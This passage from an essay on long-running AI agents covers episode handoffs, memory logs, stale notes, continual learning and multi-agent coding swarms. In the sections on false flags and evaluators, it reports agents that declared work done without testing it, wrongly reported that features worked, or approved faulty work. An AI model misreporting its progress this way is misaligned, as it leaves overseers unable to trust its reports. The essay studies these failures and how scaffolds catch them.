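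Compaction also did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up work early as it neared its perceived context limit, a behavior Anthropic's engineers called "context anxiety", so they ended the episode and started a new one with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they used, did not wrap up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the forced restarts as "dead weight". The best way to hand over work therefore depends on the model, and a scaffold built around one model's weakness can add needless overhead with the next.

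### Keeping the original record

Summaries do less damage if the originals are kept. Anthropic offers a service that stores every event of a session in a log outside the context window. Events are added to the log but never changed or removed. The agent can reread any part of the log, and if the scaffold crashes, a new copy of the scaffold reads the log and resumes from the last event.

*Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) presents Scroll, a system that lets a model search such a log by writing short programs. Only what a program prints enters the context window. When old text leaves the window, a brief headline and the text's address in the log remain to remind the model what it can look up.

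With the model Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll scored 73.1 out of 100 on questions about conversation histories of ten million tokens. Replacing the originals with summaries cut the score to 19.9, and to almost nothing on questions that called for exact values. This is a harsh test of summaries, because the summarizer had to compress an enormous history without knowing the questions. The comparison on tasks that required action was closer to ordinary work. As the material in the environment grew from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, an agent that summarized its history fell from 86.7% to 65.3%, while Scroll fell only from 89.3% to 86.7%. However, an agent without Scroll that handled its data through programs still reached 85.3%. Most of the advantage on these tasks seems to come from keeping bulky data out of the context window, and little from the searchable log.

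A system that keeps a complete log also has to do all the interpretation later. On questions that called for a summary of a long history, Scroll scored 70.5, while a system that had prepared condensed notes in advance scored 91.9.

*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The agent always has in view a short summary of its current state, which lists constraints, facts, hypotheses and tasks marked open, blocked or completed. An archive holds the original actions and results, and entries in the summary cite their supporting records by number.

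In the tool library, the agent might notice at step 6 that the database stores times in two formats. It writes down a hypothesis that this causes the double bookings, links the hypothesis to record 6, changes the code and marks the work as completed. Record 6 then leaves the prompt. The controller, an ordinary program, detects a failed test at step 24 and returns record 6 to the prompt, so the agent can reconsider its diagnosis using what it originally saw as well as what it concluded.

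Zheng and colleagues tested whether this last step matters by running a DeepSeek model three times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks under two arrangements, with the same state format and the same limit on recovered evidence. The agent solved 80.0% of the tasks when it could recover only evidence for current facts and unfinished work, and 86.9% when it could also recover evidence behind completed work. The second arrangement took almost the same time and number of tokens. In each run, it solved 14 or 15 tasks that the first missed, and missed four that the first solved. With a plain keyword search of the archive, the agent solved 83.3%, which is about half of the gain.

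The same model scored only 68.0% when given its full history, and it used eight times as many tokens. But the gap was only about two percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, with either of two models. A rival method that compresses each action and its result scored 83.8% on the SWE-bench tasks, close enough to the new method's 86.9% that the difference could be chance. The rival did slightly better when both methods used a different model. The best-supported conclusion is therefore only that an agent gains from being able to reopen evidence for work it had considered finished.

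These handoffs happened at every step within a single task, with a limit of 100 model calls. The experiment doesn't test a successor that takes over after weeks of work by others. A link to old evidence also doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the claim.

In *CarryOn*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) independently arrived at a similar division between state and evidence, and trained a small model to select the evidence. In one payment task, the model retrieved coworkers' account details from step 9 when the agent needed them at step 33. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, the agent succeeded 75.7% of the time with CarryOn, compared with 62.4% with the full history and 69.0% with the best competing method. But on a customer-support benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose compression method scored 80% to CarryOn's 75%, a difference of two tasks out of 40.

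### Work that only looks finished

An agent with good storage can still misjudge its own progress. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, failed to build a production-quality web application when given only a one-line request. It tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context partway through, so the next instance had to guess at the state of a half-built, undocumented feature. Later in a project, an instance would see that much was working and declare the job done. The feature list addresses both problems by giving the agent a small next task and showing which features are still missing.

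The list works only if its flags are right. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports that agents in the same project often marked features as complete without testing them from end to end. In the earlier arithmetic, a false "passing" flag is a bad segment that the checker has accepted. It does more harm in a chain than in a single run because every later episode will skip that feature.

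The developer Christopher Meiklejohn logged his coding agent's failures for months. The most common kind was untested work, which appeared in 31 of 64 incidents (Meiklejohn, 2026, *The Feature That Has Never Worked*). In another 19, the agent broke a rule that it could state and explain, so a note in its memory file would not have helped. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) covers two later weeks. Despite new safeguards, the agent wrongly reported that something worked in 11 of 22 incidents in the first week and 16 of 34 in the second. One person's list of failures can't show how often agents fail, but it suggests that an instance taking over a project should be wary of claims that earlier work is done.

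In 2026, Anthropic published a successor to its two-part design. The new design separates doing the work from judging it. A *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids technical detail, because an early mistake there would spread through everything built on it. A *generator* builds the features, and an *evaluator* tests the running application in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. In one project, the third stage alone had 27 criteria. If the work misses the threshold on any criterion, the generator must try again.

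At first, the evaluator identified real faults but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. Over several rounds, Anthropic's engineer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and revised its instructions. He found making the evaluator stricter much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

To compare a single agent with a three-part scaffold, the scaffold's designer asked each for a program for making retro video games. According to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffold took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's editor looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's version was playable, though one level contained a wall too high to jump. The comparison used only one request, the designer judged the results himself, and the single agent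 never got a comparable budget for further attempts.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, he stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check only after the generator had finished a build. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music-production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important gaps. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound.

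*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the scaffold often does more than the model to limit how long a task an agent can complete. Anthropic's experience suggests that this balance shifts with each model. Opus 4.6 no longer needed the stages, but without the planner it still set itself too small a project.

In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a longer example published by OpenAI, Choi (2026) gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty repository and asked it to build a design tool. The agent ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Four text files served as its memory. One fixed the specification and the definition of "done", one listed milestones with a test for each, one gave working instructions, and one recorded progress and decisions. After each milestone, the agent ran its checks and had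 to repair any failure before moving on.

The result was a working tool with live collaboration, comments and export, though Choi says it was not ready for production. The run shows what such a chain of work can achieve. Choi credits the files with keeping the agent on course, which is plausible, but there was only one run and no comparison without the files, so it is unclear how much the files helped.

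### False and outdated notes

A successor that trusts its notes also inherits their mistakes, and some notes are false from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents after conversations in which the agent made proposals that the user never answered. Between 86 and 100% of the proposals that reached memory were recorded as confirmed facts. If the tool library's agent suggested a limit of three tools per member and nobody answered, its successor might read that the library had set the limit.

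Other notes are true when written and become false later. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) isolates this case with an agent that inherits one-line notes, each based on a record in an archive. One note is based on an experiment from day 31. A record from day 68 overturns it, and the agent has to make a decision on day 79. The agent can make only a limited number of checks, and because the note reads the same whether or not the correction exists, the agent has no hint that it should check this one.

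After a fact in an agent's memory is corrected, conclusions drawn from the old version can still cause errors. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 462 questions after a correction. They were right 90.7% of the time when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the experimenters removed it. An unrelated statement of the same form and length did almost no harm (99.1%), so the damage came from the false content. The longer an error went unnoticed, the more conclusions the agent built on it. Most memory software is bad at updating these conclusions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark on which the tested systems scored 3% and 1% on two tests of whether a change reached the entries that depended on it.

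The obvious remedy is to treat notes as claims and check them against the current files. KC and Budathoki gave their successors this instruction. Claude Code makes such checks easy because the agent can both read its notes and search the live code, a combination that *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends. But a check can mislead the agent if its source is wrong. In the experiments of *Ring-0 by Default*, a false date in a file never misled the agents in 30 runs because they checked the computer's clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A tool library's agent would also be misled if it confirmed its notes with a faulty test.

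### When old sessions get in the way

Even accurate notes become harder to use as they accumulate. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking Scroll the same kinds of questions with about 50 past sessions in the log and then with about 500, most of them irrelevant. Overall accuracy fell from 94.8% to 89.6%. Accuracy on questions about a single fact that a user had stated stayed high, at 98.6% and then 100%. On questions that combined evidence from several sessions, it fell from 88.0% to 81.2%, typically because Scroll found only some of the evidence. On questions about facts that had changed over time, it fell from 98.7% to 87.2%.

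With ten times as much history, this agent therefore scores only a few points lower overall, but it loses those points on the abilities that a long project needs most. To explain why the reservation page has a certain rule, an agent may have to combine a request from March, a bug from May and a reversal in June. On the ten-million-token histories, Scroll scored only 21.9 on questions that required reasoning across sessions, and none of the three rival systems with published results scored above 26.1.

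*MemConflict* (2026) also found that longer histories worsened the performance of every memory system it tested, though less so for systems that organized their contents. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted one, three or five irrelevant sentences between the facts of simple stories. Accuracy generally fell as more sentences were added, and sentences from novels did the most harm to systems that retrieve passages by similarity, because those systems kept retrieving them.

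The notes therefore need maintenance. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten memory systems and observed that many current designs do little or no upkeep, so old entries pile up. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganizes what the agent has stored.

*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) gives some evidence for rewriting of this kind. An agent whose text memory was rewritten between sessions answered 71% of questions that drew on several sessions, while an agent without rewriting answered none. In later tasks similar to the earlier ones, the first agent also acted on 64% of twelve facts about its user, and the second on 8%. The experiment covered only three histories, and results varied widely between them. Rewriting can also introduce errors. When the experimenters deliberately corrupted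 details during the rewrite, recall across sessions fell to between 67% and 45%, depending on how many details they changed.

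## What written notes leave out and whether they can replace learning

Even complete, accurate and well-organized notes can leave a newcomer unable to do the job. A person who has worked on a program for a year knows more about it than any handover document contains, but a model starting a later episode has only that document and the files. What's missing may be information that a better note could supply, or it may be skill, in which case the model itself may have to change.

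### The understanding behind a program

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is the classic argument that documents are not enough. The computer scientist Peter Naur held that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

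His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and the first group's personal advice. Several of its major proposals still ignored facilities that the documentation described at length, and would have added patches that ruined the design's simplicity. The first group spotted these cases instantly and offered simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

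According to Naur, programmers know how each part of a program corresponds to something in the world, why it is built as it is, and how to change it to meet a new demand. A chain of episodes depends heavily on this last ability. To add a feature well, a programmer has to see which existing part it resembles, and Naur thought written rules could not capture such resemblances, just as they could not capture the likeness between two faces. Suppose the tool library starts lending out its workshop. An agent could treat the workshop as one more tool in the existing booking system, or build a second system for it. Both versions might pass every test, but the second would make later changes harder.

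Naur concluded that a program dies when its team dissolves, and that reviving its theory "merely from the documentation, is strictly impossible". By this standard, a chained project dies every few hours, when an episode ends. But Naur allowed that a new team could, with some effort, build its own theory, though it might differ from the original and conflict with parts of the code. A successor episode needs only a theory good enough to extend the program without spoiling it. It also starts closer to its predecessor than Naur's second group did to the first, because it runs on the same weights and will tend to see the same similarities.

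Naur's evidence is a few cases he remembered, with no comparison group. The compiler's slow decay is still a warning for chains of AI episodes, because a checker that tests only behaviour could accept every change that caused it.

### Knowledge that may have to be in the weights

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a broader argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), which separates information from knowledge. A scratchpad helps a model keep track of what is going on, but learning in the full sense, often called *continual learning*, adds new ways of thinking that later learning can build on. People do this by changing their brains, and game-playing systems such as AlphaZero do it by changing their weights. Byrnes writes that "there is no system of scratchpads" that could replace the 20 years a 15-year-old needs to become a world expert.

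Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a language model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The subject's concepts depend on one another, so eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication. A model produces each word fragment in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many new concepts it can build on top of one another in that pass. Its weights then stay the same, so it has to make sense of the textbook all over again on the next pass, and any notes it writes to itself only add to the text it has to process.

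One commenter replied that a model can carry results from one pass to the next by writing them down. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to itself, which its early layers can then use, and reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations well. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass. Nobody had run the experiment, so both sides were arguing from how the models are built.

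In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to use models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He complained that "LLMs don't get better over time the way a human would". He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

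Patel's saxophone example favours his argument because playing depends on control of breath and fingers, which is hard to describe in words. He accepts that summaries should work better in software, where most of the work is already text. But even there, he found that Claude Code would often reverse an optimization they had worked out together, because compaction had dropped the reason for it.

Byrnes warns readers not to infer from his argument that language models are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. On this view, the length of a project matters less than how many ideas it needs that are missing from the training data. A new field of science needs many such ideas, while a reservation page needs none, however many episodes it takes.

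### What reading, tools, longer contexts and retraining can supply

A person reading day and night would need about a century to read two billion lines. Much of what a new employee learns in the first months, such as the standard tools and how systems usually break, is in a model's weights before its first episode. The model still has to learn mostly local details, such as the history of this code and the preferences of this client. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, therefore calls Patel's difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem".

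Files can also hold tools. A student can't play an instrument from someone else's instructions, but a programmer can use a function without knowing how it works. If Monday's episode writes a program that replays bookings until two members get the same ladder, Tuesday's episode can run it. A chain can accumulate skills this way when a program can perform them. This works much better for finding a double booking than for judging whether a page looks inviting.

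Longer context windows would make some handoffs unnecessary. If a person takes in 40,000 tokens a day, a month of experience is 1.2 million tokens and three years is 44 million. Some models already accept a million tokens or more, and Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* estimates that context lengths are growing 30-fold a year. Fitting the text into the window doesn't guarantee that the model learns from it. *CL-bench* (2026) tested models on 1,899 tasks that required knowledge absent from their training data but supplied in 500 contexts. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Much stronger models have come out since February, so the figure is now mainly a baseline.

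Finally, developers can retrain a model on what its episodes produced. In a reply to Patel, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027* described a clumsy early version in which the model gets an extra training run on data from the job, at first every week and later every day. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that people on the job also learn by something like reinforcement, because they notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers both differences of degree.

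Retraining changes the weights, so it could count as learning even by Byrnes's standard, though he leaves open whether such a system would work. It also requires access to the weights, which the developer and anyone running an open-weight model have, but a customer chaining episodes of a closed model does not. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, from early 2026, noted that no frontier model could yet learn in its weights during use.

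Forecasts of when this will change differ widely. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work, while the *AI 2027* writer gave the same odds for the end of 2028. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution within 2026.

### Programming by relay

People have tried working under roughly these conditions. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that the research organization Ought ran from September to November 2018. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer. A player working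 alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. A progress report by Ought (2018) counts 281 turns, or about seven per problem. The average problem got about 70 minutes, and a single player might have needed that long even with no notes to read. Many relays stopped too early to be informative, so the low number of solutions doesn't clearly show that the method failed.

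The longest relay is stronger evidence. In it, 41 players took turns on one problem for almost seven hours, and one faulty line of code survived to the end. The program had grown so large that players struggled to find the fault in their ten-minute turns. On a different problem, three players quickly built on one another's work and solved it.

One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The best turns involved a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought found that it helped when players simplified the notes for the next person, wrote tests for the parts and kept a list of tasks. Seven years later, Anthropic's engineers built much the same practices into their coding scaffold.

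Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such problems. They had not rigorously compared it with people working alone, and some players could not have solved the problems under any arrangement. Players also needed several turns to learn that helping the next person was more useful than trying to make progress themselves. Goldhaber later commented that there was little to conclude about whether people can solve hard problems in small, separate pieces.

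Ought was testing that question in another way at the same time. It split reading-comprehension questions into subquestions for different people, who usually had 90 seconds each. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought tentatively concluded that such work is "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

The problem of time lost to catching up applies less to AI. A model reads ten pages in seconds, so the reading that used up a whole human turn would take little of an episode. Instances of one model also don't vary in skill as the volunteers did, and developers can train a model to write for its successors. The buried bug is more relevant to AI, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things, while forty-one people at least bring different habits of mind to the same code.

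Passing on an explanation can even do harm. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people took turns improving how they used a tool, and each could tell the next person only a little. Trying to pass on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from experimenting.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Recent experiments have given AI agents tasks whose rules they must discover. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with no instructions. In one of them, rewinding creates a "ghost" that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player must use ghosts to hold switches open. If a skilled human baseline takes *h* actions on a level and the agent takes *a*, the level's score is

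$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2, 1.15\right)$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets only a quarter of the credit.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games. Both could write notes and programs. In one version, the scaffold also logged every action, the plan behind it and the resulting board, and the agent could search this log with code. With GPT-5.5 and at most 500 actions per game, the log raised the average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. The gain was similar with two Claude models. Claude Fable 5, given the log and 2,000 actions, scored 94.6% on a single attempt at each game.

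The agent's own notes contributed little. When Fox and colleagues deleted all its other files after every call to the model, the agent with the log scored 40.7%, almost the same as before. Without the log, deletion lowered the score by about four points. Being able to compute with the log mattered more. An agent that could only read the log scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%.

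In one game, Fable 5 wrote a simulator based on its best guess at the rules, replayed its logged actions in the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule. This comes close to what Naur thought impossible, because the agent's theory of the game becomes a program it can test. The agent doesn't have to inherit an explanation if it can work one out again from a complete record. A game produces such a record automatically, but a log of the tool library's code wouldn't include what its members said at the counter.

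Fox and colleagues also tested learning across episodes in NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. The agent played five games in a row and kept its log from one game to the next. The score estimates how often human players who get that far go on to win. In the first game, the log made a modest difference. By the fifth, GPT-5.6's best score so far averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For the open model Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it.

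So a model with fixed weights benefited from experience, and the log helped more with each game. But all five games started from the same random seed, so at least part of the dungeon usually repeats. Some of the gain may come from remembering where things are, which is information in Byrnes's sense. NetHack's conventions are also well covered in the training data. The ARC games have new rules, but they combine familiar elements such as mazes, switches and timers, and two of the models were released after the games.

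### Research notes that explain a failure

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can continue one another's research from notes, using an MIT system called Engram. The agents look for cheap ways to copy data from one cloud region to many others within a time limit. Each agent forms a hypothesis, writes an algorithm and tests it. Before stopping, it saves its code and results in an archive and updates a short "research digest" with what it tried, what failed and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context and consults both.

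Each arrangement had ten runs of 100 tests with OpenAI's o3, an older model.

| Arrangement | Average cost of the best solution |
|---|---|
| One agent | $902 |
| One agent that summarizes its history | $765 |
| A sequence of agents that pass on only the best code | $700 |
| Engram, with code, digest and archive | $662 |
| Published human design | $626 |

Most of the improvement over a single agent came from starting fresh with good code. The written knowledge closed about half of the remaining gap to the human design. Removing the digest hurt results more than removing the archive, though neither loss was large. Rival systems that used the same model averaged between $706 and $782.

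*Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, an account by one of Engram's designers, describes a single run. The first solution cost $772. The next agent recast the task as an optimization problem for a mathematical solver, and the cost rose to $1,104. Another attempt failed. A later agent read the digest, kept the approach, shrank the problem until the solver could handle it, and cut the cost to $644. The designer credits the digest with preserving the reason for the failure, which a score alone would not have shown.

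That is less certain than it sounds, because the instructions for these runs told every agent to formulate an optimization and then approximate it. A successor could have persisted for that reason alone. Runs with the newer GPT-5.2 and no such hint provide better evidence. In those, Engram found a different method, based on dynamic programming, and averaged $622, which beat the human design. Both are standard textbook methods, though, so the result shows agents choosing and adapting known ideas across episodes. It doesn't resolve Byrnes's doubt, which is about ideas that aren't in any textbook.

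### Results that would favour each side

Byrnes's experiment would be the cleanest test. If a model trained without linear algebra could work through the textbooks over many episodes and then prove results that the books don't contain, that would show that notes can hold new concepts. If it failed, but succeeded after retraining on its own notes and attempts, the knowledge would have to be in the weights.

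A longer NetHack experiment would take fewer resources. The agent could play a hundred games, each in a new dungeon, and keep its log from one game to the next. Scores that kept rising would favour the view that records can replace learning. If they levelled off early while a copy retrained on the same games kept improving, that would favour Byrnes and Patel's view.

To test Naur's claim, a chain of episodes would have to maintain a program through a long series of unplanned changes. If the fiftieth change were as easy as the fifth, the files and notes would contain enough of the theory. If each change took more work than the last and patches piled up as they did in the compiler, Naur would be right even for successors with identical weights.

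## Splitting a project among many instances working at once

When episodes run one at a time, a project moves only as fast as one instance works, and each new episode has to catch up on the whole project. Running many instances at once can ease both problems, but it creates another because the instances change the same project without each other's context.

### How planners and workers divide a project

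Most large systems of this kind form a tree. A *planner* receives the goal, splits it into parts and gives each part to a *worker*, or to another planner if the part is still too big. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, uses planners that never write code and workers that never plan, according to *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026). For the tool library, the top planner might first write down what a reservation is (one tool, one member, a start and an end), then assign the database, the booking rules, the page and the e-mails. If the booking rules had to cover holidays, fines and repairs, a second planner could divide them further.

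A planner also has to decide how to divide the work. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compares the simple method of assigning one agent per file with a system that groups closely connected parts of a program and assigns each group to one agent.

Workers need to know which tasks are taken. At first, Cursor let agents of equal rank claim tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some also crashed while holding it. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but with nobody in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. Cursor solved most of these problems by having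 planners create the tasks.

Finally, the scaffold has to merge the results. Each worker usually edits its own copy of the code. Git can combine changes to different lines, but it reports a conflict when two workers have changed the same line, and then someone has to write a version that serves both purposes. Cursor tried sending all merges through one integrator agent but dropped it because it was a bottleneck. Its later system calls in a neutral agent only when there is a conflict.

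Some clashes never show up as conflicts. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes two Claude Code instances that each wrote a script to change the structure of a database. Both instances numbered their script 267, and the second script silently overwrote the first. To prevent this, *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that agents declare which parts of the code they intend to change, so that the scaffold can refuse incompatible claims. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as one of scheduling. Agents edit within seconds, so a warning sent after a clash may come too late.

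### Shorter calendars and smaller contexts

Dividing work among instances saves time. Forty instances could translate the tool library's page into forty languages in the time one instance needs for a single translation.

Dividing a project would help even if the workers ran one after another, because each needs to hold only part of the project in its context. The worker handling the e-mails has to know what a reservation is, but not where the buttons go on the page. Lin suspects that needing less context per worker helps a swarm scale more than parallel work does. A lone agent on a large project has to keep track of both the goal and the current detail, and tends to lose track of one.

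Smaller contexts also save computation, because a model takes its whole context into account at every step. If an agent reads 100 files of equal length, one per step, and keeps them all in its context, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 files' worth of text. If ten workers read ten files each in the same way, they process 550 files' worth in total. Caching reduces the computation that repeated text requires but doesn't eliminate it.

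Doubleword, a company that offers a swarm of this kind, compared its swarm with a single agent on one job. The swarm used 5.6 million tokens, or 2.3 times the size of the material, and Doubleword estimated that a single agent would have used about 300 million, or 125 times the size. The ratio between them is only a rough guide because the second figure is a projection for a different model.

The saving disappears if every worker has to read most of the project. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a warning from Anthropic's engineers that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that coding has fewer parts that can truly be done in parallel than research does. It recommends staying with one agent until a job clearly calls for a broad search.

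### Limits on speed

Adding instances shortens only the part of a project that they can share. If a fraction *p* of the work can be done in parallel, and *N* instances share it perfectly, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

| Instances | Speed-up if 95% is parallel | Speed-up if 99% is parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
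| 100 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91.0 |

If 95% of a project can be split among instances working in parallel, a thousand instances can finish it about 20 times as fast as one. Even a million could not exceed 20 times, because the other 5%, such as settling the design and testing the whole, can't be split. With a thousand instances, cutting that share to 1% would speed up the project far more than adding another thousand.

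Amdahl's law assumes that the parallel part can be divided evenly, which is often too optimistic. A more realistic limit is the *critical path*, the longest sequence of tasks in which each needs the result of the one before. Suppose the tool library's 24 hours of work consist of four for the definitions and the database, eight for the booking rules, five for the page, three for the e-mails and four for testing everything together. Instances can work on the rules, page and e-mails at the same time, but the project still takes 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 hours. Adding more instances can't make it more than one and a half times as fast as a single instance, unless a planner finds a way to split the rules. A failed attempt at the rules also delays the whole project, while a worker on the e-mails could fail once and start again without delaying anyone.

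Communication adds to these limits. If a thousand instances all communicate with one another, there are 499,500 links between them. If one instance leads and the others report only to it, there are 999 links. But 999 reports of 500 tokens each would fill about half of a million-token context window, so the lead would lose the advantage of a small context. Arranging the instances in a tree avoids this. With ten subordinates per planner, 1,000 workers need 111 planners and 1,110 links, and no instance deals with more than eleven others. But a message between workers in different main branches takes six handoffs, three up and three down, and each planner along the way may shorten it or drop something.

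### Cursor's SQLite comparison

In July 2026 Cursor published a test of how much coordination matters. It asked an old and a new version of its swarm to rebuild SQLite in the programming language Rust. SQLite is a small database program found in most phones and browsers. Both swarms used the same models and had the same amount of time. The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual, but not its source code, its tests, the finished program or internet access. Cursor scored the results with a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and the agents did not know about this suite.

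The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor compared the old and new versions of its swarm in four configurations. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. All four runs of the new swarm later reached 100%.

The largest difference came with Grok 4.5 in both roles. The new swarm reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one before the end of its second hour. By then, the old swarm had saved 68,000 sets of changes, about 70 times as many as the new one, and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in its whole run. In the old run, 1,173 agents had 7,771 conflicts over a single file, while the worst file in the new run had 47.

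Many of the old swarm's problems began with planners. Two planners, unaware of each other, would build the same concept in different ways, a failure that Cursor calls "split-brain design". The old Grok run ended up with 54 packages, three of them for SQL, the database query language. The new run settled on nine early. Planners that knew of each other could cause even more trouble by blocking one another with competing edits.

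In the new system, planners record decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a reference to it, and the compiler checks that the reference is valid. Workers report files that have grown too large, and an outside agent splits them. Agents had become reluctant to change the core of the program, so a worker may now change code outside its own area if it has to. One reviewer sees the worker's full transcript, another only the result, and a third only the codebase. The agents also maintain a short "field guide" of surprising discoveries, which every new instance receives at the start.

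The new swarm also wrote much less code. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model from Cursor, as worker, the old swarm scored 97% with 19,013 lines of engine code. The new swarm scored 100% with 4,645 lines. Costs varied widely between models.

| Planner | Workers | Cost of the new swarm's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
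| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 in total. The planner accounted for two thirds of the bill, although it generated few of the tokens. Paying for a strong planner and cheap workers therefore made sense on this task, though the choice of planner still mattered. Fable 5 used fewer tokens for planning than Opus did, but its workers used far more.

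Cursor was testing its own product, and its advice to use cheap workers favours a model it sells. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on the results, says that Cursor tried only some combinations of models and did not analyse the finished code in depth. It also puts the cost of the Grok run at $2,500 to $3,000, well above The Decoder's figure. The old and new systems differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped most.

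The comparison also didn't include a single agent working alone. Even the runs that used one model throughout had many instances of it working as planners and workers. The results show that good coordination beats bad coordination by a wide margin, but they don't show whether one agent with the same budget and a few more days would have done as well.

SQLite suits a swarm unusually well because its manual settles nearly every question about what to build, and its public source code was probably in the models' training data. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that the tests check only the answers to queries. They don't cover recovery after a crash or several programs using the same database file, and the code that Cursor released has no locks to protect a shared file. Most companies have no manual for the product they want, and a swarm given a vague request could quickly produce large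 amounts of the wrong code.

### One agent or several with the same budget

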